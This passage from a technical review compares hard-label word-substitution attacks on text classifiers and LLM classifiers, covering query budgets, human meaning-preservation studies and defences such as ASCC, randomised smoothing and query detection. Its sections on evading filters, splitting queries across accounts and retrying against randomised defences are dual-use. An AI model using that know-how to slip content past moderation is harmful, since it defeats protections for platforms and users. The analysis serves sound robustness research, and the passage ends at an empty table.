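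Queries per word alone do not predict how the attacks rank, though. With the same 1,000 queries on IMDB, HQA-Attack had the lowest perturbation rate against both WordCNN (2.4%, compared with 2.9% for LeapAttack and 4.3% for TextHoaxer) and WordLSTM. These models are probably easier to fool, leaving fewer changes to test during restoration. With 150 queries against WordCNN on MR, LeapAttack had the lowest rate at 13.2%, compared with 13.7% for HQA-Attack.

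LBA had a lower perturbation rate than all three in all of these tests, but its lead shrank as the budget grew. Against BERT on MR, its rate was 7.5 points below that of the next-best hard-label attack at 50 queries and 2.4 points below at 150. At 150 queries, LBA and HQA-Attack both had a similarity of about 0.874.

At much larger budgets, the order of the older attacks changes again. HLBB does worse than TextHoaxer at 1,000 queries but better on most long-text datasets if both run until they stop improving. The best attack therefore depends on whether the attacker can make a hundred queries or ten thousand.

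### Sentiment and entailment

An attacker has to change at least one word, which is 12.5% of an eight-word SNLI hypothesis but only 0.5% of an average IMDB review.

The minimum average is even higher if the hypotheses vary in length. Two hypotheses of 5 and 11 words average eight words, but changing one word in each gives rates of 20% and 9.1%, which average 14.5%. HQA-Attack's 16.0% on SNLI may therefore be close to the lowest possible rate, but its 3.6% on IMDB would include about seven unnecessary changes per review if changing one word could have been enough.

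A difference of one percentage point between two attacks also amounts to about two words per review on IMDB, but only one word in every 12 or 13 hypotheses on SNLI. In the TextHoaxer test, after-attack accuracies on SNLI and MR were similar, at 1.3% and 1.0%, so the higher perturbation rates on SNLI don't mean that the entailment model is harder to fool.

Percentage limits on changed words have odd effects on such short texts. In *PivotAttack*, TextHoaxer succeeded on 23.6% of SNLI examples with 7.7% of the words changed, or one word in 13. Ye and colleagues had reported a success rate of about 98.5% with 16.6% changed. *PivotAttack* allowed 100 queries and Ye and colleagues allowed 1,000, but a limit of about 10% on changed words probably explains most of the difference, since it would leave only the longer hypotheses open to attack. Reporting the number of changed words instead of the percentage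 would make entailment results easier to compare.

### What a like-for-like test would fix

A test that could rank these attacks would need to hold several things constant:

- **Models and texts.** Every attack should face the same trained models, identified by their released weights, and the same list of correctly classified texts. The models should include a harder one, since the IMDB results show that the order can change with the victim.
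- **Permitted words.** The synonym sets should be identical, including their size and any filters. TextHacker's tests allowed four synonyms per word and most others allowed up to 50.
- **Query counting.** Every query should count, from the first random substitution or masked copy onwards. If one attacker may store answers to avoid asking twice, all of them should be able to.
- **Limits on changes.** The same rule should apply to every attack. Better still, researchers could report success at several limits, such as one, two and five changed words for short texts, with failed attacks included in the total.
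- **Scoring code.** One program should calculate similarity for all the final texts.

Comparing the attacks needs two tests that treat the starting text differently. The first test gives every random-start attack the same initial adversarial text, with the same amount of restoration, to isolate the quality of the later search. The second lets each attack find its own first adversarial text, to measure what an attacker could achieve in practice. Only the second test can include LimeAttack and PivotAttack, because they don't start from an adversarial text.

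The query budgets should cover a wide range, and setting them per word as well as per text would help separate the effects of text length and task. On SNLI, 1,000 queries are more than an attacker needs to try every substitution that changes only one word, so a useful comparison there would need much smaller budgets.

Researchers would also need to repeat the randomized attacks with different seeds and compare them text by text. For two attacks with success rates near 30%, each tested on a separate sample of 1,000 texts, the difference has a standard error of about two percentage points. If both attack the same 1,000 texts and their outcomes differ on 6% of them, the standard error falls to about 0.8 points. Many published leads are smaller than either standard error. On SNLI, for example, PivotAttack succeeded on 25.8% of examples and LimeAttack on 25.3%.

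## Whether the altered texts keep their meaning

A changed prediction is an error only if the original label is still right. If the substitutions have turned a favourable review into an unfavourable one, the classifier is correct and the attack has failed. The success rates in the previous sections count every change of class as a success, even when the original label no longer applies.

Some of the examples that researchers chose to publish may not keep their original meaning. In one from Maheshwary and colleagues, HLBB changed "It's weird, wonderful, and not necessarily for kids" to "not definitely for kids". The two adverbs are close in meaning on their own, but "not necessarily" is a mild caution, while "not definitely" is hardly English and a reader may take it for "definitely not". TextHoaxer's replacement of "intense" with "ponderous" is more serious. Both adjectives in "an intense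 and effective film" are praise, but "ponderous" is a complaint, so WordLSTM's negative label is at least arguable.

A word substitution can change a text's meaning without changing its correct label. TextHoaxer turned "What is 13 as a fraction?" into "What is 13 as a percentage?", and the WordLSTM classifier changed its label from mathematics to business. The new question has a different answer but is still about mathematics, so the classifier made a real error. A text can also become absurd and keep its correct label. In an example from Guo and colleagues, LBA changed a restaurant's "top notch" service to "top buttocks", but a reader can still work out that the customer was pleased.

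Researchers therefore disagree about what counts as a valid adversarial text. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) lists four possible requirements: the text keeps its meaning, stays grammatical, differs in few characters, and does not look altered. The attacker's purpose determines which requirements apply. A substitution that keeps the meaning can still change the correct label. For example, replacing "why" with "wherefore" does this if the task is to tell modern from early modern English.

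### Ratings of the hard-label texts

Maheshwary and colleagues asked people to classify a random quarter of HLBB's adversarial texts from IMDB and SNLI without seeing the labels. The raters chose the original label for 96% of the IMDB texts and 92% of the SNLI texts. They also scored each text's similarity to the original as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the average was 0.93 for IMDB and 0.896 for SNLI. The SNLI average means that at least 79% of those scores were 1, although the sentence encoder's similarity score for HLBB's SNLI texts was only 0.45. The paper doesn't report the number of raters or how they labelled unaltered texts.

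The question about similarity may have made the attack seem to preserve meaning better than it did. Morris and colleagues warn that people may call two texts similar just because they differ in a few words, and recommend asking whether the changes preserve the meaning.

Ye and colleagues asked participants to rank altered texts by similarity to the original. They used five original texts from each of MR, AG News, Yelp and IMDB, with six altered versions of each, one per attack, and allowed ties. TextHoaxer and HLBB tied for the best mean rank, 3.39, and TextBugger had the worst, 3.67. Random ranking would give 3.5. The encoder's similarity scores differed much more between attacks. On MR reviews classified by BERT, TextHoaxer scored 0.673, HLBB 0.625 and TextFooler 0.567, but participants gave TextFooler a mean rank of 3.43, almost the same as the other two.

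The ranking test may have been too small to detect a difference. The ranks had a standard deviation of about 1.5, so 20 independent rankings would give each average rank a standard error of 0.34, more than the gap between the best and worst averages. Ye and colleagues do not say how many people took part. A ranking also can't show whether any of the six versions was acceptable.

In the LBA test of 2026, ten volunteers labelled the sentiment of 50 adversarial texts per attack on each of two datasets, MR and IMDB. The attacks could use 100 queries per text on MR and 700 on IMDB. Guo and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to label adversarial texts made with 50 and 400 queries. The table shows how often the volunteers and GPT-4o agreed with the true label.

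| Attack | MR, volunteers | MR, GPT-4o | IMDB, volunteers | IMDB, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLBB | 62.8% | 60.6% | 64.4% | 61.0% |
| TextHoaxer | 66.0% | 66.1% | 88.6% | 88.8% |
| LeapAttack | 67.5% | 65.5% | 86.9% | 88.9% |
| HQA-Attack | 65.2% | 62.4% | 88.3% | 89.3% |
| LBA | 70.4% | 66.2% | 90.6% | 91.9% |
| unaltered texts | not tested | 91.5% | not tested | 93.3% |

The MR figures are low for a task with two classes, where guessing gives 50%. An accuracy of 70.4% could mean that about 30% of the reviews now express the opposite sentiment. It could also mean that the volunteers recognised the sentiment of only 41% and guessed the rest. Some one-sentence reviews are unclear even before an attack, but we can't tell how many without the volunteers' accuracy on the originals. The ranking of the attacks is also uncertain, because LBA's lead over LeapAttack on MR is about one and a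 half texts out of 50.

HLBB's result on IMDB fell from 96% in its own paper to 64.4% here, probably because of the query limit. HLBB changed about 3% of the words when it could run to the end, but about 20% when limited to 700 queries. An attack that produces valid texts with thousands of queries may therefore produce poor ones with hundreds.

Changing fewer words does not always preserve more of the meaning. With 50 queries per MR review, LBA changed far fewer words than TextHoaxer, yet GPT-4o's labels matched the true labels almost equally often (66.20% for LBA and 66.11% for TextHoaxer). This may be because the words left changed are often those that carry the sentiment, since restoring them is most likely to undo the misclassification.

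An attack can fool GPT-4o too, so its disagreement with a label doesn't prove that the meaning has changed. But its figures are close to the volunteers', so it's unlikely that most of the disagreement comes from weaknesses of GPT-4o alone.

Guo and colleagues also asked GPT-4o whether it fully understood each text. It said yes for 38.0% of the MR texts altered by LBA and for 28.4% to 34.5% of those altered by the other attacks. On AG News, the rate for LBA was only 15.5%, yet GPT-4o chose the right topic for 87.4% of the texts, compared with 89.4% of the originals. A news item about football remains recognisable after several clumsy substitutions, while one wrong adjective can reverse the meaning of a short review. The paper gives no rate of full understanding for unaltered texts, so the question or the news items may partly explain the low rate on AG News.

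### Why similarity scores and synonym sets miss reversals

The Universal Sentence Encoder compares whole texts, so changing a single important word can have little effect on its score. A simple encoder might give each word a vector of length one, at right angles to all the others, and add up the vectors in a text. Replacing one word in a text of 20 different words would then give a cosine of 19/20, or 0.95, between the original and the altered text. In a text of 215 different words, it would give 0.995. The score would be the same whether the attacker replaced "brilliant" or "Tuesday". The real encoder is more sophisticated, but its score still measures overall closeness and has no special term for sentiment. Words of opposite sentiment may also have vectors less than 90 degrees apart, which would raise the score further.

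In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) paid crowdworkers to rate, on a scale of 1 to 7, whether single word substitutions from four soft-label attacks on BERT preserved the meaning. For each attack, the workers saw 100 word pairs alone and another 100 within an 11-word fragment.

| Attack | Source of replacements | Word pair alone | In context |
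|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | counter-fitted embeddings | 3.88 | 3.47 |
| PWWS | WordNet | 3.83 | 2.70 |
| BERT-Attack | words that BERT predicts | 2.27 | 2.55 |
| BAE | words that BERT predicts | 1.64 | 1.85 |

BAE had the lowest ratings although it requires an encoder similarity of at least 0.936, the strictest limit of the four. It takes its substitutes from BERT, which predicts words that fit the gap, and "awful" fits "the food was ___" as well as "delicious" does.

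TextFooler's ratings were the highest, which gives some support to the counter-fitted embeddings that most hard-label attacks use, but its average of 3.47 is still below the neutral point of 4. Counter-fitting pushes apart only the antonyms on its lists, so it doesn't separate "intense" from "ponderous", which are not antonyms but differ in whether the speaker approves. The embeddings also can't reflect a "not" earlier in the sentence. PWWS's rating dropped once the workers saw the context, which suggests that many of its synonyms were for the wrong sense of the word.

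HLBB's synonym sets can include words that are not synonyms, because they hold up to 50 words with no minimum similarity. In the LBA paper's restaurant example, LeapAttack replaced "mexican" with an ethnic slur.

The search for words that change the predicted class favours candidates that change the text's meaning. Suppose that 5 of a word's 50 candidates reverse the sentiment and that each has a 90% chance of changing the predicted class, while the other 45 each have a 5% chance. On average, 4.5 of the reversing words and 2.25 of the others will change the class, so the reversing words make up 10% of the candidates but two thirds of those that work. Their share of the working candidates grows as the classifier gets better at handling true synonyms, because fewer true synonyms then change its prediction.

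For entailment, the similarity score is also flawed because it compares the altered hypothesis only with the original one, not with the premise. Even a perfect measure of similarity between the two hypotheses could not show whether the new one still follows from the premise, as with the earlier change from "kid" to "girl".

Hauser and colleagues found that the workers were more likely to accept a substitution when either the word similarity or the sentence similarity was high. However, it is hard to choose a similarity threshold that excludes the bad substitutions without excluding many good ones.

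### Independent studies

Jin and colleagues claimed that TextFooler preserves meaning, grammar and the class that humans would choose. Morris and colleagues tested the claim about meaning by asking people to rate their agreement that the changes preserved it, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They proposed an average of 4 as the minimum for a valid attack. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the 2018 genetic attack 2.70. In one review, TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT's classification changed from positive to negative, which seems quite reasonable.

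They then ran TextFooler's search with much stricter similarity thresholds and a grammar checker. The attack's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. The remaining texts include some clear errors by the classifier. For example, BERT's prediction changed when "films" replaced "film" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd".

Hauser and colleagues came to a harsher conclusion, estimating that between 96% and 99% of the successful attacks in their study did not preserve meaning. They called an attack valid only if every substitution in it was valid, and assumed that the substitutions were independent:

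P(valid attack) = Σ p(i) qⁱ

Workers accepted 24% of TextFooler's single substitutions in context, scoring them above 5, the point for "somewhat agree". If each substitution is accepted independently at that rate, an attack that changes one word is valid 24% of the time, one that changes two words 5.8%, and one that changes three 1.4%.

The estimate depends heavily on the assumption of independence. If valid substitutions tend to occur together in the same texts, the true share of valid attacks is higher. In the extreme case, 24% of the texts would contain only valid substitutions and the rest none, so 24% of attacks would be valid however many words they changed. Hauser and colleagues argue that their estimate is more likely to be too high, because the last substitution in an attack tends to be weaker and because people judge several changes more severely than one. Their standard is also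 strict in that a substitution that fails it may still leave the correct label of the whole text unchanged.

This probably explains most of the conflict with *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021), which asked raters only about the sentiment of whole film reviews. The study used 170 IMDB reviews and a RoBERTa classifier, a relative of BERT, and each text had between three and four raters on average. The raters' verdict matched the original label for 93% of TextFooler's successful texts, 86% of the genetic attack's, and 82% of those from BAE and PSO. These shares may be slightly too high, because the analysis left out texts whose average rating was exactly neutral.

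In one of the reviews, TextFooler had changed "one of the dullest movies i ve ever seen" to "one of the neatest". Workers who saw only that phrase would surely have rejected the change, but the raters who saw the whole review gave it 1.0, the most negative score possible, because the rest of the text was clearly negative. A short MR review doesn't have enough other text to make the sentiment clear in this way.

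Mozes and colleagues also had 43 crowdworkers alter the same reviews by hand. The workers were told to preserve the meaning and could replace words but not add or delete any. They saw how each change affected the classifier's confidence. They fooled the classifier in 49% of cases, but only 58% of those texts kept their sentiment. If people often fail to preserve the meaning even when they try, substitutions that preserve it and fool the classifier may be scarce, or at least hard to find.

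In the largest of these studies, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), 378 people read over 3,000 original and altered reviews of at most 50 words. The altered reviews came from nine attacks, all soft-label. Participants gave the correct label to 88.8% of the originals and 71.9% of the altered reviews. Since people mislabelled 11% of the reviews even without alteration, the attacks account for only about 17 percentage points of the 28% error rate on altered reviews.

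Accuracy varied widely between attacks. It was 55.4% for both BAE and CLARE, which take their replacements from a language model. It was 85.9% for TextFooler and 84.2% for a faster version of the genetic attack, neither significantly lower than for the original texts. TextFooler and the genetic attack use counter-fitted embeddings, so these embeddings can apparently produce valid texts when the attack also limits how far the replacements may stray from the original. The hard-label attacks use the same kind of embeddings, but the volunteers in the LBA test labelled at most 70.4% of these attacks' MR texts correctly. A plausible cause is that the attacks start with random substitutions and a small query budget runs out before the attacker can remove them all.

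Even valid texts often looked odd. Participants suspected that a computer had altered 60.3% of the adversarial texts (61.5% for TextFooler), compared with 21.4% of the originals. The questionnaire had told them about computer-altered text, so ordinary readers would probably be less suspicious. When participants saw the original beside the altered version, they reported new grammatical errors in 40.6% of cases. LanguageTool, the checker that several hard-label papers rely on, found errors in only 17.7% of the adversarial texts. The low error counts in those papers are therefore weak evidence that the texts read well.

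### What an attacker who wants to evade a filter needs

Defenders of these attacks can reply that an attacker may not care about elegance or exact meaning, as long as the text is readable and passes a filter. Morris and colleagues give the example of someone distributing illegal PDFs. People who download such a file know that someone has altered it and don't mind if they can still use the contents. Similarly, if the victim of an abusive message understands the insult, strange wording and a suspicion rate of 60% don't matter to the sender.

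This reply does not apply to deceptive texts. A phishing email or invented news story has to look genuine to its reader, and Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that awkward wording makes such texts ineffective. The reply also does not apply when the substitutions change the text's true label. If they turn a threat into a harmless remark, the filter is right to let it through, and the sender has failed to deliver the threat.

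Word substitution is mainly useful when an attacker needs to preserve a particular message. An attacker who isn't writing for human readers, such as someone trying to distort an automatic count of favourable reviews, would not need to preserve any meaning. Writing a new review would then be easier than replacing words with synonyms.

The attacker can also read the altered texts and discard any that have changed meaning. If 70% of an attack's texts keep their message and the attempts are independent, two attempts give a 91% chance of at least one usable text, but the second attempt requires another query budget. An occasional change of meaning is therefore a minor nuisance to the attacker, but it matters much more to a researcher who runs an attack on 1,000 texts and reports the success rate without reading the altered texts.

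The published tests are only a rough guide to how well the attacks would evade a filter. They count label changes in both directions, from positive to negative and the reverse, while someone evading a filter only needs to change the label from forbidden to permitted. Film reviews may also be easier or harder to disguise than threats or advertisements.

### Success rates without label-changing texts

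The following illustrative calculation multiplies each success rate by the share of adversarial texts to which people gave the original label, which counts the rest as failed attacks. All the attacks are on BERT.

| Attack, dataset and queries | Success rate | Human agreement with the label | Adjusted success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLBB, IMDB, no limit | 98.8% | 96% | 94.8% |
| HLBB, SNLI, no limit | 94.2% | 92% | 86.7% |
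| HLBB, MR, 100 | 93.6% | 62.8% | 58.8% |
| LBA, MR, 100 | 93.6% | 70.4% | 65.9% |
| HLBB, IMDB, 700 | 88.8% | 64.4% | 57.2% |
| LBA, IMDB, 700 | 88.8% | 90.6% | 80.5% |

The attacks that had equal success rates in the LBA test score differently after the adjustment, with LBA 23 points ahead of HLBB on IMDB.

The adjusted figures for MR are probably too low, because the volunteers would also have mislabelled some of the originals. If they had labelled 88.8% of those correctly, as the participants did in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, the share of LBA's texts that kept their label would be about 79% (70.4 / 88.8), and the success rate would be 74% instead of 65.9%. This correction uses a figure from different people and reviews, so it shows only how much the missing baseline could matter.

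The attack's success rate also depends on whether texts whose label changes count as failures or are left out of the test. For every 100 correctly classified MR reviews, LBA finds about 94 adversarial texts, of which 66 keep their label and 28 do not. Counting the 28 as failures gives a success rate of 66%. Leaving them out of the total gives 66 / 72, or 92%, which is almost as high as the 94% rate without checking labels.

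Checking the texts only after the attack can make the attack look weaker than it is, because the search might have found a valid alternative if it had rejected the first result. Applying stricter limits during the search avoids this problem. With such limits, TextFooler's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%, but this may underestimate the attack. According to Hauser and colleagues, the thresholds that Morris and colleagues chose, 0.90 for words and 0.98 for sentences, also exclude substitutions that their own raters had accepted.

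## How defended classifiers and large language models hold up

Most of the results so far come from classifiers trained only on ordinary texts. An operator who expects word substitutions can train the classifier differently, change how it processes its input, or watch for suspicious queries.

Hiding a classifier's confidence scores does not stop hard-label attacks, because they use only the predicted label. At most, it makes the attacker use more queries, as LimeAttack did compared with TextFooler.

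### Training on adversarial texts

The simplest defence is to generate adversarial texts, give them the labels of the originals, and retrain the classifier with them included. The classifier then learns to rely less on the words that misled it. But a short review can have 10¹⁷ altered versions, and the new training data contains only one or a few of them. The attacker can also query the retrained classifier to look for remaining weaknesses.

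Maheshwary and colleagues made adversarial texts from 10% of the IMDB and SNLI training data, retrained BERT with them, and ran HLBB again. They report that after-attack accuracy rose by 15% and the perturbation rate by 10%, without saying whether these are percentage points or relative increases. After-attack accuracy on IMDB had been 1.1%, so it would now be 16.1% if the increase is in percentage points, or 1.3% if it is relative. Even at 16.1%, the attack would succeed on about 82% of the reviews BERT had classified correctly, assuming its original accuracy stayed at 90%.

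*LimeAttack* includes a similar test with WordCNN and 1,000 adversarial texts from MR. The attack's success rate fell from 38.2% to 35.1%, and the average number of queries rose from 22 to 25. Accuracy on unaltered reviews rose slightly, from 80.3% to 81.5%. The paper does not say whether the added texts came from the training set. If some came from the reviews used for testing, the gains in robustness and accuracy could be partly due to the classifier having already seen those reviews.

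A defender can also generate new adversarial texts during training, as the classifier changes. Ordinary attacks make this slow because they need many predictions for every text. A2T, which Yoo and Qi introduced in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (2021), uses a faster substitution attack designed for this purpose.

### Training over whole synonym sets

Another approach is to train the classifier against the worst text that the permitted synonyms can produce. If N(x) is the set of all these texts and y is the correct class, the defender looks for the model weights that minimise the average of

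max loss(x′, y), with x′ in N(x).

The defender can't try every text in N(x) but can use the model's gradients, which the attacker does not have. ASCC, from *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* (Dong, Luu and colleagues, 2021), replaces each word's vector with a weighted average of the vectors in its synonym set. The weights are positive and add up to 1, and the defender adjusts them by gradient ascent to maximize the loss.

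With the toy vectors from the TextHoaxer section, a blend of 20% "funny", 30% "comical" and 50% "laughable" is

0.2 × (1.0, 1.0) + 0.3 × (1.4, 1.1) + 0.5 × (1.8, 1.4) = (1.52, 1.23).

No word has this vector, so ASCC adds a penalty that pushes most of the weight onto a few synonyms. A classifier that gives the right answer for every blend also gives it for every real word in the set. Training makes this more likely but does not guarantee it, and protects less against synonyms outside the defender's sets. Larger sets cover more words, but if "laughable" counts as a synonym of "funny", the classifier learns to ignore a word that usually expresses contempt.

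Zhu and colleagues tested the defenses A2T and ASCC on BERT with 100 queries per text. The table gives the range of success rates across the attacks HLBB, TextHoaxer, LeapAttack, TextHacker and LimeAttack.

| Dataset | No defence | A2T | ASCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 26.5% to 29.2% | 23.5% to 25.7% | 20.1% to 23.4% |
| SST-2 | 23.0% to 27.8% | 21.3% to 22.7% | 19.1% to 20.3% |
| SNLI | 22.8% to 29.1% | 19.8% to 24.5% | 12.5% to 15.8% |

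LimeAttack had the highest success rate in every case, but its lead on SST-2 shrank from 1.7 points without a defence to 0.2 points with ASCC. ASCC was the stronger defence throughout, lowering LimeAttack's success rate by a fifth on MR and by almost half on SNLI.

The SNLI figures are hard to interpret. Nearly every successful attack should change a single word, which is about one word in 12 without a defence. With ASCC, the perturbation rate fell to between 6.4% and 7.2%, or one word in 14 to 16. With A2T, it rose to as much as 9.5%, but changing one word can produce a rate of at most 9.1% (one word in 11) when the limit is less than 10%. The tests may have used different texts or limits. If so, the large effect of ASCC on SNLI is not entirely due to the defence.

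Zhu and colleagues do not describe adapting the attacks to the defences. An attacker who knew about ASCC could take synonyms from another source, such as WordNet, to find words the defender had not included. More queries might also help. Against undefended BERT on SST-2, LimeAttack's success rate rose from 27.8% with 100 queries to between 36.5% and 42.5% with 1,000, depending on the test. A defence that only makes adversarial texts harder to find would look better at 100 queries than it is. The tables also omit the defended models' accuracy on unaltered texts, so any accuracy lost to the defences is unknown.

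### Giving synonyms the same representation

A defender can add an encoder that replaces every word in a group of synonyms with the same code before the text reaches the classifier. If "film", "movie" and "flick" share a code, the classifier receives the same input whichever word the attacker chooses, so swapping one for another can't change the class and wastes a query.

It is hard to decide where one group of synonyms ends and the next begins. "Funny" is close to "comical", "comical" to "laughable", and "laughable" to "ridiculous". If a defender puts all four in one group, the classifier can no longer use them to distinguish praise from ridicule. Splitting the group between "comical" and "laughable" keeps that distinction, but an attacker can then cross the boundary by replacing one of those two words with the other.

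If the encoder covers 40 of the 50 candidates for each word, a review with ten replaceable words has 11¹⁰ distinguishable versions, or about 26 billion, instead of 51¹⁰. But the remaining candidates may include the ones that worked best before the defense. An attacker who can work out the groups, perhaps because the defender built them from public word vectors, can skip the covered synonyms and use every query on the others.

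Neither Maheshwary and colleagues nor Zhu and colleagues tested their attacks on an encoder of this kind, nor on the randomised defences described next.

### Randomised and certified predictions

A classifier that uses *randomised smoothing* makes many randomly altered copies of the text, for example by masking most of the words, classifies each, and returns the most common class. Bethany and colleagues list this technique among the main defences against adversarial texts because it can provide a *certificate*, a proof that no alteration of a given size changes the answer.

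Suppose that each copy shows k of the text's n words and that the attacker has changed d words. Copies that show none of the changed words are the same as before, so the attack can affect at most a share

Δ = 1 − C(n − d, k) / C(n, k)

of the copies, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from n. With two classes, if a share p of all possible copies of the original receives the correct class, the answer is safe as long as p − Δ is above one half. For a 20-word review with four visible words, Δ is 0.20 for one change and 0.37 for two. A review with p = 0.75 is therefore safe against any single substitution (0.55) but has no such guarantee against two (0.38). In practice, the defender estimates p from a sample of copies, so the certificate holds only with high probability.

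An adapted attack can't break this guarantee unless it changes more than d words. But long texts require heavy masking. HLBB changed about seven words in an average IMDB review of 215 words. If each copy shows 11 words, Δ is 0.31 for seven changes, so the classifier would have to recognise the sentiment from those 11 words more than 81% of the time (p > 0.81). The certificate also covers substitutions that reverse the text's meaning, in which case it guarantees the wrong answer.

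Fresh random copies for every query have a second effect, because the same text may receive different classes on different occasions. Most hard-label attacks treat one answer as final. Suppose that HLBB replaces six words in a 20-word review and that the classifier would label each of the six intermediate texts correctly 90% of the time. The chance of at least one wrong answer is

1 − 0.9⁶ = 47%.

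After that answer, the attacker stops substituting words and starts restoring the original ones. The classifier usually assigns the correct class again, so the attacker concludes that every substitution is necessary and keeps them all. When the attacker submits the text, the attack fails nine times out of ten.

Later stages make the problem worse. An attacker who tries 100 candidates that each fool the classifier only 5% of the time will see about five apparent successes. Most of the attacks keep whichever adversarial text is most similar to the original, so they may well end up with one that succeeded by chance. TextHacker's weights are less sensitive to a single wrong answer because they combine many answers, and PivotAttack estimates probabilities when it looks for pivot words. But both accept a text as adversarial after one query.

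The attacker can respond by submitting each text several times and taking the majority answer. If each answer is wrong 10% of the time, five queries reduce the error to 0.9%, but a budget of 100 queries then covers only 20 texts. Repetition helps much less close to the decision boundary, which is where restoration deliberately moves the text. Telling whether a text there receives the wrong class 45% or 50% of the time takes about 270 queries.

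Randomness also has a drawback for the defender, because someone trying to get a message past a filter may need only one mistake. A message that slips through 10% of the time has a 65% chance of doing so at least once in ten attempts. The defender can prevent this by always using the same random copies for the same text. Repeating a query then gives the attacker no new information, but an attack can again rely on each answer staying the same.

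### Limiting and detecting queries

The operator of a classifier could also detect attacks by storing recent queries and counting how many closely resemble each new one. Two versions of a 20-word review that differ in one word share 19 of their 21 distinct words, or 90%, whereas two unrelated reviews share far fewer. Most steps in HLBB, LeapAttack and HQA-Attack produce pairs that differ this little.

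TextHacker's random start replaces most of the words that have synonyms, so the first text may share little with the original and would be harder to notice than the small steps of the local search that follows. Comparing the texts after an encoder has merged each group of synonyms would expose even the random start, because substitutions within a group would produce identical texts.

Legitimate users also send near-duplicates, for instance when they edit a draft or fill in a template. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, and the detector catches 95% of attackers and wrongly flags 0.1% of other users. It will flag about ten innocent accounts for every attacker. An attacker can also split 100 queries among 20 accounts, so the operator has to compare texts across accounts as well as within them.

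Rate limits on queries are simpler but mostly just delay an attack. *LimeAttack* cites a typical limit of 200 calls a minute for Hugging Face's free service. At that rate, an attack with 100 queries would take half a minute, and HLBB's roughly 10,000 queries for an IMDB review would take 50 minutes. A limit on the total number of similar texts would hinder HLBB more, though an attacker could switch to a method that needs fewer queries. Bethany and colleagues use language models to rewrite whole sentences and allow only ten queries per text, which might be too few to trigger a detector designed for word substitutions.

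Zhu et al. and Guo et al. limited the number of queries in their tests, but neither group ran its attack against a detector. Their results therefore show what an attacker can achieve within a query limit, but not whether the classifier's operator would have noticed the attack.

### Language models used as classifiers

An operator can ask a large language model to classify text instead of training a classifier. If the service returns only the class, the attacker is in the same position as with a trained classifier. Guo and colleagues tested LBA on the 7-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA 2, an open model from Meta, and Vicuna, a conversational model derived from it. They also tested it on a model they call GPT-4o. The table gives success rates and perturbation rates, with BERT for comparison.

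| Model | MR, 50 queries | Yelp, 200 queries |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 90.7%, 14.0% | 97.1%, 8.2% |
| LLaMA 2 | 89.6%, 14.9% | 63.1%, 12.9% |
| Vicuna | 96.6%, 11.4% | 74.7%, 9.8% |
| "GPT-4o" | 71.7%, 19.8% | 50.7%, 22.3% |

On short reviews, LLaMA 2 and Vicuna were about as easy to fool as BERT. On Yelp, LLaMA 2, Vicuna and "GPT-4o" were all much harder to fool than BERT, although part of the difference may come from the 200-query limit, since one pass over a 152-word review can use most of those queries. The success rates again come from the random start that the attacks share, but LBA did reduce the number of words changed. Against "GPT-4o" on MR, it changed 19.8% of the words, compared with 31.8% for HQA-Attack, the next best attack.

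These texts are heavily altered, with a perturbation rate of 22.3% on Yelp, or about 34 changed words per review, compared with 12 for BERT. Guo and colleagues did not ask people to read the texts that fooled the language models. The volunteers' 70.4% agreement on LBA's MR texts against BERT is probably an optimistic estimate for the texts against "GPT-4o", but even if it applied, the success rate on MR would fall from 71.7% to about 50%.

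It is unclear what this last model was. The paper gives its full name as GPT-4o-mini-tts-2025-03-20, but "tts" normally stands for text-to-speech, and a model that produces audio would be an odd choice for classifying reviews. Guo and colleagues may have used GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, or something else, so the result can't be assigned to a particular model without their code or a correction.

Guo and colleagues also don't give their prompt. For LLaMA 2 and Vicuna, they set the temperature, which controls how random the output is, to 0.1 and allowed up to 15 tokens. At that temperature, an answer close to the boundary can still vary between queries, so some successes may be chance answers of the kind described above. It is unclear how they counted replies that named neither class.

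Zhu and colleagues attacked five models on 100 MR reviews each, with 100 queries per review. They instructed every model to classify the sentence as positive or negative and answer with one word. The models received no examples or training for the task (*zero-shot*).

| Model | Original accuracy | Success rate | Perturbation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART-Large | 87% | 42% | 5.2% |
| DeBERTa-Large | 79% | 52% | 5.8% |
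| Flan-T5-Large | 93% | 28% | 5.6% |
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) | 82% | 61% | 4.8% |
| ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) | 92% | 25% | 5.6% |

LimeAttack was allowed to change less than 10% of the words, while LBA had no such limit, so ChatGPT's 25% does not show that it was more robust than the newer model in Guo and colleagues' test. The results for ChatGPT and the much smaller Flan-T5 are also too close to rank the two models on only 100 reviews.

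Zhu and colleagues conclude that models with higher original accuracy resist attacks better. Part of this relationship may come from their formula for the success rate, which divides the number of wrong final answers by the total number of texts. Taken literally, the formula counts reviews the model misclassified before the attack as successful attacks. ChatGPT's 25% would then include 8 original errors, leaving 17 successes among 92 correctly classified reviews, or 18%. For GPT-3, the corrected rate would be 52%. The two most accurate models would still be the most resistant to attack.

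In a separate test, ChatGPT classified 20 adversarial MR texts from each of five attacks on BERT. Four texts each from LimeAttack, LeapAttack and TextHacker also fooled ChatGPT, as did two each from HLBB and TextHoaxer. The samples are far too small to show that the first three attacks work better on ChatGPT than the other two.

*PivotAttack* reports results for two newer but much smaller models, Google's Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters, released in 2025, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion. Liang and colleagues tested both models with prompts alone. They also fine-tuned Qwen2.5 for each task by training small additional matrices while leaving the original weights unchanged. The sentiment prompt asked for 0 (negative) or 1 (positive). The Yahoo Answers prompt listed ten numbered topics and included a few examples, although the paper calls both prompts zero-shot. The table gives each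 model's original accuracy, followed by PivotAttack's success rate with 100 queries.

| Dataset | Gemma 3, prompt only | Qwen2.5, prompt only | Qwen2.5, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
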